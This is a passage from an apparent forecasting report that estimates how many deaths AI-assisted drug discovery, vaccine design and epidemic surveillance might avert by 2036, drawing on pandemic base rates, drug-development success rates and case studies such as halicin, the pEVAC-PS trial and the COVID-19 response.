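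The two approaches roughly agree, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because simulations also need past epidemics to set their assumptions, and both approaches rely on the same few large ones. "As bad as COVID-19" can also mean several things. Marani and colleagues wrote in 2021, before most of the 22.1 million excess deaths in WHO's current estimate had entered the statistics. The yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 22.1 million people may therefore be lower than their estimate of 2%.

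### How large an epidemic could become

Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb studied the size of epidemics in *Tail risk of contagious diseases*, a 2020 paper. They collected 72 epidemics from the past 2,500 years that had each killed at least 1,000 people, and analysed the death tolls both as recorded and scaled up to today's population. They used extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that concentrates on the largest observations. In a heavy-tailed distribution of this kind, the chance that an epidemic exceeds a very large size x falls roughly as

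P(size > x) ∝ x^(−α)

A smaller α means a heavier tail. If α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite unless something limits the size of an event. Cirillo and Taleb found values below 1. Marani and colleagues, who measured intensity instead of deaths, found 0.71. With that value, doubling the intensity of an epidemic reduces its probability by only about 39%, since 2^(−0.71) is about 0.61.

The true mean must be finite, because an epidemic can't kill more people than exist. Cirillo and Taleb used a mathematical transformation to build in this limit and got a finite mean. They still found a heavy tail after varying the old death tolls, which are often guesses, and dropping some of the epidemics. This is good evidence about the general shape of the distribution but weaker evidence about the next pandemic, because the list includes plagues that spread before anyone knew about bacteria. The paper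 also gives no yearly probability, so a forecaster must get one elsewhere.

Recent history shows the same pattern as the long record, with even fewer events. The influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968 killed about a million people each, and the 2009 pandemic killed a few hundred thousand. The 1918 influenza and COVID-19 account for more than 90% of the deaths in these five pandemics, so any estimate of the average depends almost entirely on those two.

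The baseline also depends on how one adjusts the 1918 flu's death toll. Historians' estimates range from about 17 million to 50 million or more, in a world of 1.8 billion people. The same share of today's 8.2 billion would be roughly 80 to 230 million. Modern medicine should reduce that, because many victims in 1918 died of bacterial pneumonia, which antibiotics can often cure. But people now travel far more, and a larger share of them are old. If an epidemic of this size comes once in 400 years, it adds 200,000 to 570,000 expected deaths a year before any allowance for medicine. The upper end is more than the expected deaths a year from an epidemic like COVID-19, if that has a 2% chance of happening each year.

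### Adding epidemics to the baseline

Suppose each year has a 2% chance of an epidemic that kills 22.1 million people. The expected number of deaths is 0.02 × 22.1 million, or 442,000 a year. The median annual death toll doesn't change, because such an epidemic starts in only 2% of years. Even if each one lasted four years, only about 8% of years would include any of its deaths. Other published probabilities, with the same death toll per epidemic, give a wide range of expected annual deaths.

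| Yearly chance | Basis | Expected deaths a year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | Two events since 1900 | 354,000 | 15% |
| 2% | Marani and colleagues; lower estimate of Madhav and colleagues | 442,000 | 18% |
| 3% | Upper estimate of Madhav and colleagues | 663,000 | 26% |
| 3.3% | Upper estimate in the center's 2021 article | 729,000 | 29% |
| 6% | Marani and colleagues' 2%, tripled | 1,326,000 | 46% |

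In all five rows, the most likely number and the median number of such epidemics between 2027 and 2036 are both zero. At 2% a year, the median rises above zero after 35 years, when the chance of at least one epidemic passes 50%.

These estimates of expected deaths are probably too low, because the published probabilities are for epidemics at least as bad as COVID-19, and some would be far worse. Suppose the chance of exceeding 22.1 million deaths is 2% a year, and larger death tolls follow the formula above with α = 0.71. If the largest possible epidemic kills ten times as many people as COVID-19, expected deaths rise from 442,000 to about 1.3 million a year. If it kills a hundred times as many, which would be more than a quarter of the world's population, they rise to about 3.2 million. Historical data can't determine how many people the largest possible epidemic would kill.

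This helps explain why published averages differ so much more than published probabilities. Victoria Fan, Dean Jamison and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2018 that pandemic influenza causes more than 700,000 expected deaths a year, while the simulations by Madhav and colleagues average 2.5 million a year for respiratory epidemics. Over ten years, these averages give about 7 million and 25 million deaths. That gap is larger than the difference between assuming that deaths from existing diseases fall by 2% a year and assuming that they don't fall.

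A forecaster should therefore report deaths from existing diseases and from new epidemics separately before adding them, and state the assumed limit on an epidemic's size. The probabilities here mostly describe natural epidemics, so human-caused epidemics need a separate estimate that includes the risk that would exist without AI.

### Technical progress already in the trend

New technology caused part of the past fall in deaths. WHO credits malaria programmes with averting 15 million deaths since 2000, through bed nets, better drugs and other measures. A forecaster who extrapolates the trend therefore assumes that new tools will keep arriving and spreading at about the same rate. Adding every future drug as a benefit of AI would then count some of them twice.

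Suppose deaths from existing diseases fall by 2% a year in the baseline, and a forecaster expects AI-designed medicines to reduce them by another 1% a year. Deaths would then fall from 6.9 million in 2026 to 5.1 million in 2036, instead of to 5.7 million, and the medicines would avert about 550,000 deaths in 2036. But if ordinary research would have produced equivalents of half those medicines, the 2% already includes their effect, and AI would avert only about 280,000 deaths that year.

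Some of the past trend is due to AI. Since 2021, for example, WHO has recommended software that reads chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. If the baseline is a world in which AI stays as it was at the end of 2026, it should include that software and any wider use of it after 2026. Only the further improvement from later AI should count as a benefit.

If new products already on the way spread quickly, deaths could fall faster than the past trend without any further progress in AI. Lenacapavir, an injection that prevents HIV and lasts six months, had reached 175,000 people in nine African countries by October 2026, and UNAIDS expects generic versions at $40 a year from 2027 (UNAIDS, *Ending AIDS starts with access*, 2026). Malaria vaccines are in use in 25 countries. A forecaster who expects these products to spread quickly should lower the baseline for HIV and malaria deaths now, or the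 improvement will later look like an effect of AI.

The same problem arises with epidemics. COVID-19 caused 22.1 million excess deaths even though researchers, some of them already using AI, developed vaccines within a year. A forecaster who uses that death toll as the baseline for a future epidemic is therefore already assuming a response about as fast as the one in 2020, and should credit AI only with time saved beyond that.

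## Estimating deaths averted by drugs and vaccines for existing diseases

A new drug or vaccine averts no deaths until people receive it, usually more than ten years after researchers start looking for it. So far, AI has mainly helped with the work done in the first few years. A forecaster therefore needs to know how long the later steps take, how often products fail along the way, and whether AI is changing those later steps too.

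### From target to patient

Drug development usually starts with a target, such as a protein that a bacterium needs to survive. Chemists look for molecules that act on the target, improve the best ones, and test them in cells and animals. In phase 1 trials, researchers give the drug to a few dozen people, mainly to check its safety. In phase 2, they test it in up to a few hundred people to find the right dose and look for early signs of benefit. In phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment, often in thousands of people. Regulators then decide whether to approve it. Vaccines go through much the same steps, except that researchers design an antigen, the part of a vaccine that the immune system learns to recognise.

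In a 2010 paper in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, Steven Paul and colleagues estimated how long each stage of development takes at large drug companies and what share of projects complete it.

| Stage | Years | Projects that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Finding molecules that act on the target | 1.0 | 80% |
| Turning them into a promising lead | 1.5 | 75% |
| Improving the lead | 2.0 | 85% |
| Animal and other safety tests | 1.0 | 69% |
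| Phase 1 | 1.5 | 54% |
| Phase 2 | 2.5 | 34% |
| Phase 3 | 2.5 | 70% |
| Approval | 1.5 | 91% |

The stages take 13.5 years in total, including 8 years after the first human trial begins. Multiplying the percentages shows that about 4% of all projects, and about 12% of those that reach phase 1, end in an approved drug. Phase 2 has the lowest success rate because it is usually the first real test of whether the drug helps patients.

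These estimates are old, but later ones are no more encouraging. BIO, the American biotechnology industry association, studied the decade to 2020 and found that 7.9% of drugs entering phase 1 were eventually approved, taking 10.5 years on average from phase 1 to approval.

Chi Heem Wong, Kien Wei Siah and Andrew Lo estimated in 2019 that 25% of drugs for infections and 33% of vaccines that enter phase 1 trials win approval, compared with 14% of all products. In 2020 they estimated that companies win approval for about 40% of their vaccines, while universities, governments and charities do so for only 7%. Part of the gap is probably because academic groups run early trials without planning to bring a product to market. The gap still matters for diseases of poor countries, where companies see little profit and public or charitable money pays for much of the work.

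An approved vaccine can take years to reach the people who need it. The first malaria vaccine, RTS,S, finished its phase 3 trial in 2014 and received a favourable opinion from the European regulator in 2015. WHO then asked for pilot programmes, which began in 2019, and recommended the vaccine for wide use in October 2021. Cameroon started the first routine programme outside the pilots in January 2024, almost ten years after the trial ended. Even then, 12 countries had to share the first 18 million doses. Designing the vaccine faster would not have shortened this delay.

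### Where AI has saved time

AI has saved the most time in searching for molecules. Computer screening can finish in days a search that traditionally takes months or even years, according to *Advances in deep learning for antimicrobial research*. Nature's *AI has designed thousands of potential antibiotics. Will any work?* reports that some teams now go from a design to tests on cells in one to two weeks. Insilico Medicine, a company that uses AI throughout its drug discovery, said in 2025 that its projects had taken about 13 months on average to produce a candidate ready for the formal safety tests that precede human trials. The equivalent stages take 4.5 years in the table above, though Insilico's starting point may not be exactly the same.

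AI can also help explain how a drug works. Researchers at MIT and McMaster University used it to predict how a new antibiotic, enterololin, attacks gut bacteria, and then confirmed the prediction in the lab. The work took about six months. Such studies can take 18 months to two years, or more, according to MIT's *AI maps how a new antibiotic targets gut bacteria*.

All of these comparisons set an AI project against a typical project, because nobody develops the same drug both with and without AI. Enterololin's mechanism might have been easy to find, and companies publicise their quickest projects. The savings are large enough that some of the effect is surely real, but a forecaster shouldn't assume every project will save as much.

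There is much less evidence that AI shortens trials, approval, manufacture or delivery. Companies use it to choose trial sites, recruit patients and draft documents for regulators, and each could save weeks or months. It is harder to measure how much sooner the finished product arrives, because a trial that recruits quickly may still have to wait for enough participants to fall ill.

If AI shortened the stages before human trials from the table's 5.5 years to 1.5, and the later stages took as long as before, a project that began in January 2027 would win approval in mid-2036 instead of mid-2040. In a forecast that ends in 2036, the product would still avert almost no deaths, because it would have only a few months to reach anyone. AI's effect on deaths before 2036 therefore depends mostly on products already in development.

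### The antibiotics that AI has found

The best-known examples of AI drug discovery for infections are antibiotics, and the first to attract wide attention was halicin, in 2020. Researchers at MIT trained a neural network on 2,335 compounds to predict from a molecule's structure whether it would stop *E. coli* from growing. They then applied it to more than 100 million other molecules, as *Addressing antimicrobial resistance* describes. Halicin, once studied as a diabetes drug, killed a wide range of bacteria and worked in infected mice. Its structure is unlike that of existing antibiotics, so bacteria that resist those drugs may not resist it.

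Six years later, halicin has still not gone beyond preclinical work, meaning tests in laboratories and animals, according to *Recent advancements in artificial intelligence applications for the mitigation of antimicrobial resistance* (2026).

Several more candidates have followed. *Nature meets machine* describes abaucin, which researchers found by a similar method and which acts selectively against *Acinetobacter baumannii*, a bacterium known for drug resistance. In 2025 an MIT team moved from searching existing molecules to designing new ones, generating millions of hypothetical compounds and arriving at two leads, NG1 against drug-resistant gonorrhoea and DN1 against MRSA, a resistant staphylococcus. *Current State of the Fight Against Antimicrobial Resistance* reports that both worked in mice. In 2026 some of the same researchers used AI to screen 6 million molecules for a gonorrhoea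 treatment and tested the best one on a small device lined with human cells, according to Nahas (2026), in *Scientists infected a 'vagina on a chip' with gonorrhea*.

None of the AI-designed antibiotics had entered human trials by spring 2026, according to Nature. Enterololin may be among the first to do so. Jon Stokes, who leads the work at McMaster, hoped in 2025 that it would be ready for human trials within three years (McMaster University, *Researchers discover new antibiotic for IBD*). In April 2026 he received more than $2 million for animal studies and trial planning (Dillon, 2026, *McMaster researcher awarded more than $2M from Weston Family Foundation*). If trials begin in 2028 and take the usual eight years, approval would come in 2036.

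Even an approved antibiotic might avert few deaths. Enterololin's developers intend it for Crohn's disease and similar bowel conditions, and gonorrhoea rarely kills. Drugs against *Acinetobacter*, MRSA or resistant *Klebsiella*, which Stokes's company is also pursuing, could save many more lives. The upper limit is roughly the 1.14 million deaths a year that resistance itself causes. No single drug would come close to that, because it would work against only some bacteria, and those would develop resistance to it.

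In October 2026 the start-up Radical Numerics announced that it had used AI to design bacteriophages that were given to a patient with a resistant infection. The bacterium was *E. coli* and had resisted both antibiotics and the available phages (Bender, 2026, *AI-Designed Phage Treatment of Resistant Bacterial Infection*). The new phages eliminated the patient's bacteria in laboratory tests, but the company has not said whether the patient got better (EconoTimes, 2026, *Radical Numerics Says AI-Designed Phages Were Given to One Patient*). Treatments made for one person can reach that person years before a conventional drug could. It is unknown whether doctors could do the same for thousands of people, and without a comparison group it would be difficult to tell how many of them the phages saved.

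### Do AI-discovered drugs succeed more often?

AI could also avert deaths by raising the share of products that succeed. In a 2024 paper in *Drug Discovery Today*, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found 24 AI-discovered products that had completed phase 1. Of these, 21 (88%) had succeeded, well above the 54% in Paul's table. In phase 2, 4 out of 10 had succeeded, which is close to the usual range.

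This pattern makes sense. Drugs often fail phase 1 because they are toxic or the body absorbs them badly, and AI can help chemists avoid such molecules. In phase 2, drugs more often fail because acting on the target doesn't help the patient, which a better molecule can't fix.

Putting 88% and 40% into the table, and leaving phase 3 and approval unchanged, would raise the chance of success from phase 1 onwards from 12% to 22%. But the 40% comes from four successes in ten products, which is too few to rely on. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 12% to 74%, which gives an overall chance of 7% to 41%. Most of these products were also for cancer and other non-infectious diseases, and companies decide for themselves which products to describe as AI-discovered.

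More recent counts have not settled the question. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy that works with drug companies, reports a 2026 analysis that found 117 AI-enabled products from 63 companies had entered human trials. Of these, 60 had completed phase 1 and 8 had completed phase 2. Completing a trial doesn't mean succeeding in it, and the count leaves out failures at each phase, so a forecaster can't use it to estimate success rates. For now it makes sense to assume that AI-discovered drugs do somewhat better than other drugs in phase 1 and about as well after that.

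### The Cambridge vaccine trial

In June 2026, researchers at the universities of Cambridge and Southampton published the first human trial of the vaccine pEVAC-PS. They want it to protect against sarbecoviruses, a group that includes the viruses that cause COVID-19 and SARS, as well as many bat viruses that might one day infect people. The Cambridge team used AI to look for features that these viruses share and designed a single antigen that combines them (Lutton, 2026, *Researchers test single vaccine built to prevent future coronavirus pandemics*). The vaccine is made of DNA, which a person's own cells use to make the antigen.

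The University of Southampton's *Southampton helps trial new 'universal vaccine' technology* (2026) describes the first human test of a vaccine whose active component researchers had designed entirely by computer. South Korea had approved a partly computer-designed COVID-19 vaccine in 2022, which displayed a piece of the natural virus on a computer-designed particle. Its maker paused production within months because so few people wanted it.

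The trial enrolled 39 healthy adults aged 18 to 50, all of whom had already had two or three COVID-19 vaccinations. Each person received two doses, 28 days apart, at one of four strengths. Staff tried each higher strength only after checking the safety of the one before. The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Phase I vaccine study of pEVAC-PS coronavirus vaccine*, describes it as open-label and non-randomised, so volunteers knew what they were getting and were not assigned to doses at random. Nobody received a placebo or another vaccine for comparison.

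In the trial's *Journal of Infection* paper, *Phase I trial shows needle-free pan-Sarbecovirus vaccine is safe*, Faust concludes that the vaccine was safe and well tolerated. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Universal coronavirus vaccine clears first human safety trial*, volunteers had no serious adverse events. They reported 121 other medical problems, all mild or moderate, and the researchers judged that the vaccine had at least possibly caused 23 of them. One person had seven severe symptoms, which the researchers attributed to a case of COVID-19 that began at about the same time. This is a good result for a first trial, but 39 people are too few to rule out uncommon harms. Finding no serious reactions in a group that size is consistent with a true rate as high as 7%.

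The antibody response was weak and did not clearly rise with the dose. The researchers measured how well antibodies blocked the viruses in only the two highest-dose groups. One group improved against Omicron BA.1 and the other against Delta, but neither improved against the original SARS virus, which is the more interesting test for a vaccine meant to work across the whole virus family. Blood from six volunteers did contain antibodies that recognised parts of the virus that rarely change. Foster notes in *Preventing the next pandemic using AI-designed vaccines* that such antibodies may protect in ways the blocking tests do not measure.

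One possible explanation is the trial's timing. It ran from December 2021 to September 2023, through successive waves of Omicron, so volunteers started with different levels of immunity and some caught COVID-19 during the study. A vaccine has less room to raise antibodies in people who already have plenty. The delivery method could also be the problem, even if the antigen is good, because DNA vaccines have tended to produce weaker responses in people than in animals. The same antigen can go into an mRNA or protein vaccine, according to Clinical Research News' *DIOSynVax Advances Broadly Protective Vaccine Platform with Phase 1 Proof of Concept* (2026). A third possibility is that the design doesn't work well enough in humans.

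*A computationally designed antigen eliciting broad humoral responses against SARS-CoV-2* reports that, in guinea pigs, the designed antigen produced significantly more antibodies against the original SARS virus than a comparison antigen from the COVID-19 virus did. The human trial did not reproduce that advantage, but the volunteers' earlier infections and vaccinations make a direct comparison unfair.

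The university's announcement overstated the results when it said the trial proved the "effectiveness" of this way of designing vaccines. The researchers measured antibodies and side effects, and a trial of 39 people was too small to show whether the vaccine prevents disease. A larger phase 2 trial comes next. A forecaster could start with the usual success rate for vaccines that have completed phase 1 and lower it somewhat because of the weak response.

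The trial also shows that little of the timetable depends on vaccine design. Its ISRCTN registry entry, *A phase I safety, immunogenicity and dose escalation study*, dates the study from May 2020 to September 2024, and the results came out in June 2026. This first trial, in 39 people, took six years from its official start to publication. According to Clinical Research News, the Cambridge spin-out DIOSynVax has finished the animal work for its next product, an influenza vaccine, and could begin manufacturing it in 2027 if it finds the funding.

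### Amodei's argument for much faster progress

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects AI to do far more than speed up a few early stages. In an October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that in the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives, it would bring about the progress that human biologists would otherwise have made in 50 to 100 years. By powerful AI he meant systems that are smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, can run in millions of copies, and can design and direct experiments by themselves.

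He thinks that a small number of discoveries, such as gene editing and mRNA vaccines, account for a large share of progress in biology, and that small groups of talented researchers often make them. Many of these discoveries could have come years earlier because the necessary knowledge already existed. So if AI supplied a huge number of talented researchers, such discoveries might come ten times as fast. He chose ten rather than a thousand because experiments take time, data are limited and people have to agree to changes. He expected reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections.

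If deaths from existing infections fell by 2% a year for 50 years, they would drop by 64%, from the baseline's 6.9 million in 2026 to about 2.5 million. If AI achieved those 50 years of progress in the next ten, about 3 million fewer people would die in 2036 than in the baseline. This rough calculation attributes the whole past decline to biology, but clean water, rising incomes and foreign aid also contributed, and AI biologists would not speed those up.

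Sceptics reply that biologists usually have enough ideas and that the delays come from later steps, most obviously trials. A vaccine trial has to continue until enough participants have caught the disease, and no amount of intelligence can speed that up. Amodei answers that trials are slow largely because so many drugs barely work, and that a very effective drug can be tested quickly.

The statistics support him on this point. Suppose a trial gives a vaccine to 10,000 people and a placebo to another 10,000, and 0.3% of unvaccinated people catch the disease each year. If the vaccine prevents half of all cases, researchers need about 90 cases in total to have a 90% chance of detecting the effect. They would see 45 a year, so the trial would take two years. If the vaccine prevents 90% of cases, they need only about a dozen, which would take less than five months. Regulators would still want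 longer follow-up to check safety and how long protection lasts. For example, none of the 2,134 women who received the injection lenacapavir in its first large HIV prevention trial became infected, and the researchers stopped the trial early. American regulators still did not approve it until almost four years after the trial had begun.

Biology is a harder problem for Amodei's argument. Jack Scannell and colleagues showed in 2012 that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950, even though screening and chemistry had become much faster. Scannell and Jim Bosley later attributed this to laboratory and animal tests that often predict poorly what a drug will do in people. In their model, a small improvement in those predictions helps as much as screening ten or even a hundred times as many molecules. If they are right, AI that only produces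 more candidates will help far less than AI that improves the tests.

Amodei expected AI to do the second as well, through better laboratory models and simulations. That could happen, but it requires data that barely exist yet. GARDP (2026), a non-profit that develops antibiotics, notes that good data are sparse for many of the properties a successful antibiotic needs, so researchers have to generate data while they build their models. The ordinary phase 2 success rate of AI-discovered drugs suggests that AI had not solved this problem by 2024, although those drugs came from older and much weaker systems than Amodei had in mind.

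Money limits progress even when the science is ready. In 2018 the tuberculosis vaccine M72/AS01E prevented about half of lung disease cases in a phase 2 trial. Its phase 3 trial began only in 2024, after the Gates Foundation and Wellcome had agreed to provide about $550 million. For antibiotics, the financial problem is low sales, because doctors try to use new ones as little as possible to delay resistance. The American company Achaogen won approval for an antibiotic in 2018 and filed for bankruptcy in 2019. Many large companies have stopped developing antibiotics, and three now do much of the research that large companies still carry out, according to CIDRAP's *Report highlights ‘spots of progress’ in a challenging landscape for new antibiotics*.

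AI may make antibiotics cheaper to discover, but discovery is the cheap part of developing a drug. Jim Collins, whose MIT laboratory found halicin, thinks that discovering 15 to 20 promising new antibiotics could cost surprisingly little (*AI Discovered Antibiotics*, The Cognitive Revolution podcast). The grant to prepare enterololin for trials is less than 1% of the cost of the tuberculosis trial. Governments can also change the incentives. The EU recently approved a voucher that gives the developer of a novel antimicrobial an extra year of protection on another of its medicines, or lets the developer sell that right (Politico, *Number of drug candidates to fight superbugs shrinks significantly*, 2026). A policy like this might do more for antibiotic development than a better AI model would.

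Amodei largely concedes the point about delivery. He guessed that about half of the health benefits might reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years, and he called for deliberate efforts to make that happen. Much of the burden of malaria, tuberculosis and HIV is in poor countries that are now losing aid, so his estimate implies a long delay between the discoveries and the fall in deaths.

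The objections are strong enough that a forecast to 2036 should not use Amodei's prediction as its central case. They are weaker for a forecast to 2050, because products discovered in the 2030s could be in wide use by then. The evidence so far does not refute his prediction, which is about what powerful AI will do in ten years, because only two years have passed. Signs that he was right would include AI-designed products succeeding unusually often in phase 2 trials, or regulators accepting much shorter trials.

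### A worked example

An invented vaccine shows how these uncertainties affect the number of deaths. Suppose a disease kills 1.2 million people a year, about as many as tuberculosis, and a vaccine prevents half of those deaths among the people who receive it. Coverage rises by 10 percentage points a year until it levels off at 80%. In any year:

deaths averted = yearly deaths × effectiveness × coverage

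In the first year, this gives 1.2 million × 0.5 × 0.1, or 60,000 deaths averted. Now suppose AI brings the launch forward by two years.

| Year after the earlier launch | Coverage with AI | Coverage without AI | Extra deaths averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 60,000 |
| 2 | 20% | 0% | 120,000 |
| 3 | 30% | 10% | 120,000 |
| 8 | 80% | 60% | 120,000 |
| 9 | 80% | 70% | 60,000 |
| 10 | 80% | 80% | 0 |

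The earlier launch averts 120,000 extra deaths a year from the second year to the eighth. The benefit then shrinks, reaching zero once coverage has levelled off in both cases. The extra deaths averted total 960,000, which equals two years of deaths averted at full coverage. These numbers would be smaller if the disease were already declining for other reasons.

The table assumes that the vaccine works, that countries adopt it quickly and that the two years are due entirely to AI. Changing those assumptions reduces the estimated benefit a lot. The next table shows the expected extra deaths averted in each year for which the figure above was 120,000.

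| Chance of success | Yearly rise in coverage | Share of the speed-up owed to AI | Expected deaths averted a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 points | 100% | 120,000 |
| 33% | 10 points | 100% | 40,000 |
| 33% | 5 points | 100% | 20,000 |
| 33% | 5 points | 50% | 10,000 |
| 7% | 5 points | 50% | 2,000 |

The 33% is the success rate for all vaccines entering phase 1, and the 7% is the rate for those without a company sponsor. Slower uptake halves the yearly benefit but makes it last about twice as long, so the total stays the same if coverage eventually reaches 80%. However, much of that total would fall outside a ten-year forecast.

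The share of averted deaths due to AI is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. A vaccine could arrive two years early because AI found the antigen sooner, because a charity paid for later trials before earlier ones had finished, or because regulators worked faster. Developers can say which steps AI shortened, and a forecaster can check their claims against similar projects that did not use it. Time saved on one step averts deaths only if the next step can start earlier as a result. Finding an antigen a year early does not bring the vaccine forward if the project then waits a year for funding.

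For a single vaccine with a 33% chance of success, the median number of deaths averted is zero because the vaccine will probably fail, but the mean in the second row is 40,000 a year. With many products for different diseases, some will almost certainly succeed, so the median moves closer to the mean. Several vaccines for the same disease add less than the sum of their separate benefits, because a person protected by one does not need another.

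AI may also make success more likely, which calls for a more general formula:

expected deaths averted by AI = yearly deaths × effectiveness × (chance of success with AI × coverage with AI − chance of success without AI × coverage without AI)

Suppose AI raises the chance of success from 33% to 40% as well as saving two years. In the fifth year, coverage is 50% with AI and 30% without it, so AI averts about 60,000 expected deaths, compared with 40,000 from speed alone. By the tenth year, the earlier launch no longer averts additional deaths, but the higher chance of success still averts about 34,000 expected deaths a year, and continues to do so for as long as people use the vaccine and nobody develops an equivalent. Over a long period, finding products that would otherwise have failed or never existed averts more deaths than launching the same products slightly sooner.

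The launch date matters most in a forecast that covers 2027 to 2036. If the vaccine succeeds and AI moves its launch from 2034 to 2032, the vaccine averts 540,000 more deaths by the end of 2036, compared with 60,000 more if AI moves the launch from 2038 to 2036. A vaccine that could launch in 2032 is probably already in human trials, so AI can no longer save time on its design.

A more realistic case for this period would be a vaccine about to enter phase 3, with AI saving six months by speeding up recruitment, paperwork and manufacturing. Coverage would then be 5 percentage points higher than without AI, which would avert 30,000 deaths a year if the vaccine works. Multiplying by the success rates for phase 3 and approval in Paul's table gives an expected 19,000 or so deaths averted a year, or roughly 100,000 over five years. This is only about 0.15% of the 62 to 68 million deaths that the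 baseline implies for the decade.

Amodei's scenario belongs in the forecast as a small chance of a very large benefit. Suppose a forecaster gives it a 5% chance and thinks it would avert 1 million deaths in 2036, after allowing for delays in delivery. That adds 50,000 to the expected number of deaths averted that year, more than twice what the phase 3 vaccine adds, but hardly changes the median.

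## Estimating how much AI speeds the response to a new epidemic

The response to a new epidemic goes through many of the same steps as ordinary drug development, but in months instead of years. Health workers notice the outbreak, and scientists identify the cause and work out how it spreads. Developers then design, test and make vaccines and treatments, and health services deliver them. Meanwhile, governments try to slow the spread with measures such as isolating patients or closing schools. AI averts the most deaths when it speeds up a step that is delaying the others, and vaccine design was not such a step in 2020.

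### How long each step took in 2020

Chinese scientists released the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 10 January 2020. The first vaccination outside a trial was on 8 December, according to *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022), and used Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine. American regulators authorised Moderna's ten days later, and Moderna has published the date of each step in its vaccine's development.

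| Step in Moderna's project | Completed in 2020 | Days taken |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | 13 January | 3 |
| Making the first batch and starting the first human trial | 16 March | 63 |
| Early trials and preparation for phase 3 | 27 July | 133 |
| Phase 3, up to the first result | 16 November | 112 |
| Further safety data and authorisation | 18 December | 32 |

Design took three of the 343 days, so making it instantaneous with AI would have saved less than 1% of the time. The National Academies committee explains that design went so quickly because researchers had already spent years on MERS, a related coronavirus, and had learned how to stabilise the spike protein that the vaccine imitates.

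Researchers published the shape of the COVID-19 virus's spike protein on 15 February 2020. AI could now predict the shape of a similar protein in hours, according to the committee. But Moderna had settled its vaccine design a month before the shape was published, so knowing it sooner would probably not have brought the vaccine forward.

Trials took most of the time needed to develop a COVID-19 vaccine. Moderna needed almost three months to enrol 30,000 volunteers, gave them two doses four weeks apart, and then had to wait for enough of them to catch the disease. American regulators also wanted about two months of safety data after the second dose. AI might speed up enrolment, but it can't shorten the gap between doses or the safety follow-up.

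### Detecting and tracking an outbreak

AI systems scan news reports, social media and health records for early signs of an outbreak. One system, HealthMap, detected a "cluster of pneumonia cases of unknown etiology" in China that turned out to be COVID-19. The Associated Press reported that HealthMap sent its alert on 30 December 2019, less than an hour before human editors at the disease-reporting service ProMED sent a more detailed one. HealthMap rated the event's seriousness at only 3 out of 5. WHO declared an international emergency a month later, so a faster alert might have made little difference.

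Earlier action could still save many lives, because epidemics grow exponentially. If infections double every four days, a government that acts eight days sooner faces a quarter as many infections. AI would have a large effect if its warnings were reliable enough for governments to act on them before doctors had confirmed many cases.

The best evidence that AI can improve surveillance in a real epidemic comes from Greek airports in 2020. Greece could test only some arriving travellers, so it used a reinforcement learning system, which learned from each day's results whom to test next. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2021 that the system found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have. They didn't measure how many deaths this prevented.

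AI did much worse at diagnosing COVID-19 from chest scans. Michael Roberts and colleagues reviewed 62 published models in 2021 and found that none was fit for clinical use, mainly because of poor data or methods.

During an outbreak, epidemiologists use models to estimate how fast the disease spreads, how many people it will infect and what different policies would do. In *Artificial intelligence for modelling infectious disease epidemics*, Kraemer, Tsui and colleagues (2025) reviewed how much AI could help with each task and expected the gains to be uneven.

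| Task | Expected gain from AI | State of the methods in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating spread and severity | Incremental gains in speed and accuracy | Some available in standard software |
| Forecasting cases | Possibly faster and more accurate forecasts | Combining several models is standard practice, but the newest AI models were unused |
| Comparing policies | Perhaps limited, because conventional models capture the effects of interventions better | Needs custom models |
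| Surveillance | Better value from each test | Early research, little use |
| Analysing pathogen genomes | New ways to anticipate variants and design vaccines | Early research |
| Making public health decisions | Better choices, learned from people working with AI | Theoretical |

AI could cut the time some models take to run from weeks to hours. Advisers could then answer a minister's question the same day, but this would save lives only if the answer led to a better decision. The review's account of which methods were ready is probably out of date, because AI has improved since. The scarce and biased data that the review warns about are harder to overcome with a better model. Eric Topol, one of the reviewers, likewise says in Stewart and van Elsland's *AI could save lives and transform pandemic preparedness* that AI's potential depends on continuous surveillance and worldwide collaboration.

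The Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo shows how hard it can be to get good data. The country declared the outbreak on 15 May 2026. The cause is Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the better-known Zaire type of Ebola. By 2 December the outbreak had killed 6,209 people with confirmed infections, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Health workers were following up between 79% and 84% of patients' contacts each week, against a target of 95%. A model can help decide where to send a tracing team, but the team still has to reach the contacts, and insecurity, poor phone coverage, lack of transport and fear all made that harder.

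### Designing vaccines and treatments

Vaccine design can take much longer than three days when scientists know less about the virus. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) funds vaccines against epidemic diseases. Its designers needed three months to design an antigen for Lassa virus but only three weeks for Junín virus, from the same family, according to CEPI's *Getting ahead of pandemic threats with better, faster, AI vaccine design*. They now have designs for 15 viruses in that family and expect to need only days or hours for a new one. They attribute the speedup largely to what they learned from the earlier viruses, so it shouldn't all be credited to AI.

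AI could save more time on antibody treatments. In 2020, researchers had to find recovered patients and isolate antibodies from their blood. The National Academies committee expects AI to eventually design antibodies from a virus's genetic sequence, before anyone has recovered.

So far, AI's clearest success against a new disease has been finding a use for an existing drug. In February 2020, the British company BenevolentAI used AI to search medical knowledge for drugs that might treat COVID-19, and suggested the arthritis drug baricitinib. American regulators first authorised it nine months later, in November 2020, and trials took most of that time. The British RECOVERY trial later gave baricitinib to about 4,000 hospital patients and found that adding it to other treatments reduced deaths by 13%. By June 2020, RECOVERY had already found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid chosen without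 AI, cut deaths by about a third among patients on ventilators.

### Trials, manufacture and distribution

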